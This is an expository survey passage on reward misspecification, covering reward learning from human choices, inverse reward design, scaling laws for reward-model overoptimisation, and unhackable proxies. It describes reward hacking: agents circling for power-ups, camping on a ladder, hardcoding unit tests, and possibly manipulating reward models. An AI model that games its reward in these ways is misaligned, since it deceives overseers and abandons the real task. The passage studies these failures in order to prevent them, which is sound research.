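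That argument works for narrow groups. If a designer could describe a broad group of safe outcomes that was almost always reachable, p would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall to a few bits. But such groups are hard to describe. For example, "no blackouts this year" also covers outcomes in which the agent has altered the simulator and made a later blackout more likely.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment, finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward and never receives an updated proxy. Developers usually stop training a language model before deploying it, and the deployed model may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe.

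They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However few bits a designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure that together produce a better result than the contemporary value, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others in the actual environment. The agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the uninformed policies)

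where λ sets the optimisation pressure. A small λ keeps the agent close to behaviour that is known to be harmless. The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists, but not how to find it, and limiting the pressure also limits how useful the agent can be. Cross and colleagues also favour limits on optimisation, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top share of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

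### When maximising a score does no harm

Ignoring a feature is harmless if the best state has as little of it as possible anyway. Neth gives an example in which x + y can be at most 5 and the true value is x + 2y, but the proxy counts only y. If neither feature can fall below 0, maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, which has a true value of 10, the highest possible. Minimal Balance does not hold here because a unit of y always adds twice as much value as a unit of x, while both count equally towards the limit of 5.

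A flawed score can also be safe when a system has no harmful way to raise it. AI systems trained to maximise their score in the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out rows of bricks, have learned to play better than people. The score isn't a perfect measure of what a person might want. Bricks further back are worth more, so the system goes for those first, even if a person would rather finish quickly. But the system can only move a paddle, and it can't score highly while playing badly.

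OpenAI got a different result when it trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent scored more by driving in circles and collecting the same three power-ups over and over, so it kept crashing, caught fire and never finished the race. In both games, people who play well tend to score well, but only CoastRunners offered a way to score highly without racing. The Breakout system would have a similar shortcut if it could edit the program that keeps the score.

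## False assumptions about people in reward learning

A developer who can't write down a safe reward function for a task can try to learn one from people's choices and actions. This requires a model of how people's goals lead to their behaviour, and every model in use is simplified and partly false. Some of these errors barely affect the learned reward, while others can reverse it.

### The standard model of choice

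Most reward learning methods assume that people tend to choose the better option and otherwise make random mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to fit reward models, can include a number β that represents how reliably a person picks the better option. The odds of choosing option 1 over option 2 are then e^(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. At β = 0 the choice is random, and mistakes become rarer as β grows. The *Boltzmann-rational* model extends this to any number of actions and to actions with later consequences. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the best return the person can expect after taking that action.

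A computer learns a reward by working backwards from a person's choices. Suppose she prefers reply A to reply B 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and B to C 75 per cent of the time (3 to 1). With β at 1, A's reward must be ln 9 = 2.2 points above B's, and B's must be ln 3 = 1.1 points above C's, which puts A 3.3 points above C. The model therefore predicts that she will prefer A to C 96 per cent of the time (27 to 1), even if nobody has asked her to compare them.

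People's mistakes often follow a pattern. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions short-sightedness and undue optimism among many known biases. People can also misunderstand their tools. Someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm may move it the wrong way, and the robot then infers the wrong goal.

Standard models also assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that people discount *hyperbolically*, which means steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. For example, someone might prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. No constant discount factor fits both preferences, because an extra 30 days would shrink both amounts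 in the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. A learner that assumes a constant factor has to model the switch as noise or as a difference in what the person wants.

An example in *Human irrationality* (2021) shows how such a mistake can arise. A person in a grid world can walk to a reward at the bottom or a better one at the top, but she looks no more than four steps ahead, so she sees only the bottom one and walks to it. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference far more than the biases did. Some biases even made the reward easier to infer when the learner knew about them. Flawed choices can be informative because a perfect chooser takes the better option whether it is better by a little or a lot, so her choices don't show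 how much more she values it.

The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she can't really judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, by her true reward, of the options the robot assumes she had. The robot takes it as the best of them and so moves strongly towards the opposite reward. The paper finds that some errors about people's options do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure might deliberately err in the safer direction.

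Developers keep using the Boltzmann model partly because it fits people better than perfect rationality does. It gives every action some chance of happening, so a single mistake doesn't contradict it, and its probabilities are easy to calculate even with a large neural network. The alternatives are also difficult, because researchers have built models of particular biases by hand, but people have many biases at once. Skalse and Abate report that an attempt to learn the biases from data ran into serious practical problems. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) judges that rewards learned with the Boltzmann model often work better than handwritten ones, although agents can still exploit the learned rewards.

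### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't work out both people's goals and their mistakes from behaviour alone, however long it observes them. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same policy from it.

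Suppose Ben plays decent chess but loses a game he could have won. Each row of the table explains all his moves.

| What Ben wants | How he chooses his moves |
|---|---|
| To win | With some skill and the usual human mistakes |
| Nothing | He would make these moves whatever he wanted |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| To avoid making exactly these moves | As badly as possible |
| To lose | As in the first row, but working against his own goal |

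The explanations predict the same behavior from Ben in every situation, so watching more games can't show which is right. This is worse than the usual ambiguity about rewards, which an observer can often reduce by watching a rational person in different environments. Without further assumptions, anything an assistant does for Ben will, under some possible reward function, lose at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function.

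When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation of Ben's play is enough to reproduce his policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The explanations in the three middle rows need only the policy's shortest program and a few extra lines. Wanting to lose is about as simple as wanting to win, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

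The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three middle ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give evidence for this last step but don't prove it. Their theorems also assume a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code, as they do in most ordinary languages.

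Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone can't supply these. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions. Asking Ben what he wants doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and a learner has to assume that he knows his goals and reports them honestly. They cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

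Fairly weak assumptions can rule out many wrong explanations of what a person wants. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, then a player who loses a game isn't trying to lose, and he isn't trying to avoid the moves he makes. The Boltzmann model is a stronger assumption of the same kind. No such model will be exactly right, so developers need to know how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

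### Which errors ruin the inferred reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in its model of the person a learner with unlimited data can tolerate. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model infers a reward function whose best policies are correct if, in every situation, the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best action most often. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern.

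The rest of the inferred reward may still be wrong. Suppose a commuter takes the best of three routes 50 per cent of the time, the second-best 10 per cent and the worst 40 per cent, because a misleading road sign sends her that way. The learner correctly ranks the best route first but ranks the worst second. If the best route closed, an assistant using the inferred reward would recommend the worst.

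A reward learner can be wrong about β, which sets how reliably people choose well, and still be guaranteed to rank all policies correctly. An error in β only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number, which doesn't change the ranking. Any other false assumption about people removes the guarantee. If the learner assumes that people always choose perfectly, there is no guarantee when its model of people is wrong in any way.

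Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how large the errors in an inferred reward can be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are typically about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

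Suppose a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop somewhere on the way. Her discount factor is 0.99 per step, but the learner assumes it is 0.98. The learner can add 980 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it without changing how well the reward fits her choices. The two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.98, since 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, but at her real discount factor they add up to 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10. An assistant that plans with her real discount factor and the inferred reward will avoid the stop, even if stopping is 5 points better for her.

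These added rewards are a case of potential-based shaping, which is safe only at the discount factor the designer used to calculate it. Even if the two discount factors were closer together, larger added rewards could still cause the same error.

The learner can go just as badly wrong if it is slightly mistaken about what actions do. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right might move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Her reward function might give 1 for each of those moves, or it might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Stepping right earns an average of 1 under both functions and stepping left earns −1, so she steps right in either case. On a dry floor, where steps always go straight, the first function favours stepping right and the second favours stepping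 left. A learner that wrongly assumes the floor was dry will therefore infer that she likes moving straight right, even if she has the second reward function.

| What a Boltzmann learner gets wrong | What it is still sure to get right |
|---|---|
| How reliably the person chooses (β) | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of her mistakes, if the best action is still the most common | The best policies |
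| Her discount factor, even slightly | Nothing, in the worst case |
| What her actions do, even slightly | Nothing, in the worst case |

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. A sensible learner wouldn't add 980 to one reward and subtract 1,000 from another for no reason. Restricting the learner to simple rewards could rule out many of the bad pairs, but the true reward has to be among those that remain. The measure of distance is also strict, because it ignores the size of rewards. If a person chooses one option 50.1 per cent of the time, a tiny error in the data makes the other look better. Under this measure, that is a complete reversal, even though the person hardly cares which option she gets.

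Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also start with a bad case, in which the person behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but the inferred reward is far from the true one. To construct it, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

They then make an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Among other things, it rules out a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Under this assumption,

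average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, and c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Suppose one option is truly 1 point better than another. The model predicts that a person will choose it 73 per cent of the time, but she is more careful than that and chooses it 80 per cent of the time. With plenty of data, the learner infers a difference of ln 4 = 1.39 points, so the squared error is 0.15. The divergence is about 0.013 and c is 0.16 in this case, so the limit is 0.16, just above the actual error.

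In tests on grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of human behavior didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward. This held for several simulated biases and for one derived from real people's play. Skalse and Abate object that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails. Another objection is that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

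The two sets of results are compatible, because one covers every possible reward function and the other covers people whose choices change smoothly with their goals. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, but a developer can't assume that a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct reward.

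### Treating means as ends

The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons also assumes, falsely, that people judge a short clip of an agent's behaviour only by the rewards within it. Van Roy gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, this assumption implies that people will have no preference, but most would choose the clip in which it gets closer.

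Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people score a clip by adding its rewards to the value of its final state, meaning the benefit they expect from then on. Suppose this value is 2 higher when the robot ends closer to the treasure. People then choose the clip that ends closer 88 per cent of the time, and the standard procedure fits these choices by assigning a reward of 2 for being closer. The robot can keep collecting that reward without ever picking up the treasure.

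Their three-state example shows how much harm this can do. The agent leaves a waiting state with probability 0.01 per step, crosses a stepping stone with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a reward M of 100, then returns to the waiting state. This cycle earns an average of 0.97 per step. The value of a state here is how much more than this average the agent can expect to collect starting from that state.

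If the waiting state has a value of 0, the values of the other two states follow. From the goal, the agent collects 100 in one step and returns to the waiting state, so the goal's value is 100 − 0.97 = 99.03. From the stepping stone, it loses 1 and moves to the goal, so the stepping stone's value is −1 − 0.97 + 99.03 = 97.06. If people compare single steps in this way, the standard procedure learns these values as rewards. The stepping stone then appears almost as good as the goal, although its true reward is the lowest of the three.

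The table compares this learned reward with the true reward and with a milder proxy whose only error is giving the stepping stone a reward of 5.

| Reward function | Average per step from making the rounds | Average per step from staying on the stepping stone |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy with 5 for the stepping stone | 1.03 | 5 |
| Reward learned from single-step choices | 1.92 | 97.06 |

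An agent that maximises either proxy will stay on the stepping stone forever. Much less confusion would be enough. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion as the weight d in a proxy of the form

(1 − d) × reward + d × value

after any shift or rescaling that doesn't affect preferences between policies. In this example, the agent stays on the stepping stone if d is more than about 2 per cent.

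The main theorem extends this to any fixed degree of confusion, however small, if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. A second theorem covers rewards learned from single-step choices that fully reflect value. With a leaving chance of 0.01, the agent gets stuck whenever M is more than about 1.01. Making the rounds is worthwhile only if M is more than 1, so the learned reward fails in almost every version of the example where the goal is worth pursuing.

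An environment is vulnerable to this problem when its most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay in promising states with low rewards. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both properties. The player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, which ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because it could reach the top rung repeatedly but finish the level only once.

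Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Patients first practice resisting the urge for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward learned from therapists' choices between transcripts would probably be positive for the short periods too. A cured patient no longer needs therapy, so the system could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise than by curing anyone. A company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck on another intermediate step.

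Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but it is safe because it doesn't keep rewarding the agent for staying in a promising state. Something similar happens if people judge an action by comparing it with the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite work showing that a reward learned from exact judgements of this kind keeps the same best policies. But agents did poorly in experiments where the learned reward only approximated those judgements.

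A more direct remedy is to change the model of the person. Van Roy describes a method that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns both reward and value from people's choices. The new assumption about people is more realistic, but people's expectations can also be mistaken. In environments like the three-state example, the method would also have to separate reward from value very accurately, because a weight of 2 per cent on value is enough to cause the failure.

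### A written reward as evidence

People also make mistakes when they write rewards themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to encounter lava, so her reward doesn't penalise driving into it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into the lava.

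The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × U)

Here U is the average true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

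P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last term is the probability the robot gave that true reward before it saw what Alice wrote.

Suppose Alice can write a reward that penalises grass, which leads the robot along 12 squares of dirt, or one that doesn't, which leads it along 8 squares, 4 of them grass. Each square lowers a route's value to her by 0.5. If she dislikes grass, each grass square lowers it by another 1, so the first route is worth −6 to her and the second −8. With β at 1, she writes the reward that penalises grass 88 per cent of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the second route is worth −4, and she writes the reward that penalises grass only 12 per cent of the time. A robot that starts at even odds and sees that reward should therefore put the probability that she dislikes grass at 88 per cent.

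Neither route contains lava, so Alice's reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as before. This uncertainty indicates where the learner should stop drawing conclusions from the proxy, which is part of the interpretation step in Hughes's account of models.

The robot also has to act cautiously given that uncertainty. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the average is 0, and a robot that went by the average would drive through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it sample many possible true rewards and choose a route that does well under the worst of them.

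Researchers tested inverse reward design on maps of a simulated world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every kind of terrain in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could mistake lava for its target, but the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

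A harder version had no separate signal for lava. The robot observed each square as 50 numbers, and the researchers fitted the written reward only to examples of dirt, grass and targets. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava when the reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

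The same caution makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead of always avoiding them. Their method also requires the robot to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which is practical in a small grid but hard in a complex world. The method works only if the robot considers a reward close to the true one.

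Inverse reward design doesn't need the written reward to be correct everywhere, but it applies the Boltzmann model to the designer's choice of a reward instead of an action. It therefore assumes that designers choose nearly optimal rewards for the training environment and that their remaining errors are random. The robot must also have correct information about which environment the designers had in mind.

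The assumption fails when the written reward already causes bad behaviour in training. For example, if a learner assumed that the bicycle agent's designers had chosen its reward well, it would take the agent's riding in circles as evidence of what they wanted. Similarly, if unit tests let a model hardcode the answers during training, inverse reward design would treat hardcoding as behaviour the designer probably approved of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave designers' systematic errors to future work.

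## How far a learned reward can be optimised

A reward learned from people will be wrong in places, because every workable model of how people choose is partly false. Training on it usually improves the true reward for a while, but may then start to lower it. Finding the point where the decline begins takes a lot of work, because a researcher would have to keep asking people for fresh judgements to track the true reward throughout training.

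### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judgements by using a large reward model instead. They treated the score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small model and recorded its scores from both the small model and the gold model.

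The experiments used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected. With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become and averages it over the outputs of the new policy. If a model used to give an answer half the time and now always gives it, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate it as ln n − (n − 1)/n. They write d for the square root of the divergence and fit the gain in true reward, R, with two formulas:

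Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly its curve bends downwards. The table applies the best-of-n formula with α at 1 and β at 0.25, which are illustrative, not measured. A gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the true reward.

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
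|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under this formula, stopping too early loses fairly little, since a developer who goes only half the distance to the peak still gets three quarters of the maximum gain. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

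Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ greatly from the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 replies by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a true reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a higher true reward than the sponge.

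### What moves the turning point

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true reward fell. More data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same set made no difference.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the result may not extend to much larger models.

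KL divergence isn't a comparable measure of optimisation across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

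Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the true reward and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of the true reward and W is the variance of the error. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. The true reward then rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers might always be better in the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any it was trained on.

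Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes and training a new reward model on them. If α and β stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance, the formula predicts an extra true reward of βd ln k. With β at 0.25 and d at 4, four rounds would add about 1.4. This prediction can hold only up to some number of rounds, since otherwise a developer could raise the true reward without limit by dividing the same distance into smaller steps.

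The gold model also leaves out the error that arises because real labellers sometimes prefer a reply that only appears to do what they want. This error means the true objective can fall even while the labellers' approval is still rising. The language models in these experiments were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

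### Results on newer models

Some training methods use human comparisons to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too. They treated GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted their results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of replies didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

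Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with current open models to measure how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each and recorded the highest true reward it reached.

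This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation between peaks, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell which of the two curves is right for this proxy. The tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root of the logarithm when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held, with a looser fit, when random noise changed a third of the labels.

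A simple model explains why the growth is so slow. Choosing the best reply is like choosing the largest of many random numbers. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million only 4.9. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M replies, and the model assumes that it carries no information about any others. A learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2M, or of the share p that suits the current prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that

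gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The largest divergence worth allowing rises from about 7 to about 13. Beyond that point the comparisons can't support any further gain, and the developer risks overoptimisation.

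The assumption that comparisons carry no information about other replies is false for a neural network, which generalises from the replies it has seen to similar ones. The curve still fitted well, so the assumption may do little harm here, but it makes the exact limits an unreliable guide for developers. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-n and a method that reweights sampled replies. They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human judges.

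### Proxies that can't mislead

A designer would prefer a proxy with no turning point. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if it never ranks one policy above another that has a higher true reward. Ties are allowed, so the proxy may score two policies equally even when their true rewards differ. Raising an unhackable proxy can never lower the true reward, however the policy is trained.

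Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, because it never ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two, even though it ignores the kitchen.

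A small change in the true reward can make an unhackable proxy hackable. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each room as 1. The proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

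Allowing the robot to act at random also makes the proxy that ignores the kitchen hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The second policy has a lower proxy reward than the first (0.5 versus 1) but a higher true reward (1.5 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens to every simplified proxy once all policies are available. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Such an agent can reach every level of reward between the worst policy and the best by mixing the two. Suppose another policy is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best policy by the true reward, but as good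 as an 80 per cent chance by the proxy. A 70 per cent chance of the best policy is then better than this policy by the true reward but worse by the proxy. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy has the same place on both scales.

When there are only finitely many policies to consider, some proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant is always unhackable. But a neural network can adjust its probabilities continuously, so its possible policies don't form a short list. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help either.

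Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are better seen as aids to training than as specifications to maximise. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable, including those that improved the true reward for a long time in Gao's experiments. Knowing that a proxy is hackable is thus little help in predicting how soon it will do harm.

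### The geometry of the turning point

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* why the true reward often rises before it falls. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The return is then the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and each reward function determines the direction in which the return rises fastest.

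Suppose a chatbot receives hard questions and greetings equally often and decides how often to answer each at length. Let x be the share of hard questions that get a long answer and y the share of greetings that do, so that each possible policy is a point in a unit square. The true reward is 3x − y, but the proxy is 3x + y because raters liked long answers in general. Training that follows the steepest path up the proxy raises x three times as fast as y until x reaches 1.

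| Stage | Long answers to hard questions | Long answers to greetings | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Edge of the square | 100% | 40% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Highest proxy reward | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Until training reaches the edge, longer answers to hard questions help more than longer greetings hurt. At the edge, training can raise the proxy further only by making greetings longer, which lowers the true reward. In general, if the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart and training starts inside the solid, the true reward rises at first. The path has to turn each time it meets a new face, and the true reward may begin to fall after any turn.

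This suggests when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward's direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. As long as the path's direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy's, it is less than 90° from the true reward's, so the true reward must be rising. In the example, the two rewards are about 37° apart, so the limit is about 53°. The path along the edge is 72° from the proxy's direction, so the designer stops on reaching the edge, where the true reward is 2.6. Stopping for good makes sense because Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy rises ever more slowly along a steepest path, so later stretches can't come back within the limit.

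The rule guarantees that the true reward never falls before training stops, whichever reward within the angle is the true one, but the designer may stop unnecessarily. If long answers to greetings were just as good as long answers to hard questions, the true reward would be x + y, which is only 27 degrees from the proxy. The rule would still stop training at the edge, with a true reward of 1.4, although further training would have raised it to 2, so a third of the possible gain would be lost. Karwowski and colleagues prove limits on how much reward early stopping can lose, and derive a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain.

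A designer rarely knows θ. If their estimate is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, training stops almost at once. The rule is therefore most useful when the designer has independent evidence about the true reward, such as a sample of careful human ratings.

Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the true reward falls. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. Falls were less severe for agents that gave little weight to the distant future, which is a second benefit of the shortened planning horizons discussed by Jiang and colleagues. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how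 often language-model training goes wrong.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers usually limit optimisation with a penalty instead of a stopping rule. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the standard method, which maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped moving away from the reference sooner, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

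Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a good proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the behaviour of a reference policy, and use this to derive a different penalty. The mathematics is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation, which must be positive. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can exploit this error only by producing some outputs more often than the reference policy did, and the most it can gain from doing so is the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². This is the average, over the reference policy's outputs, of (new probability / old probability − 1)². Rearranging gives

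true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

so a designer who maximises the proxy gain minus that square root is raising a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. For an agent that takes many steps, the same calculation works with the frequencies of states and actions that Karwowski and colleagues use.

The two divergences treat rare outputs very differently.

| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
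|---|---|---|
| A common type of reply goes from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| A rare exploit goes from 0.01% to 10% | 0.60 | 99.8 |

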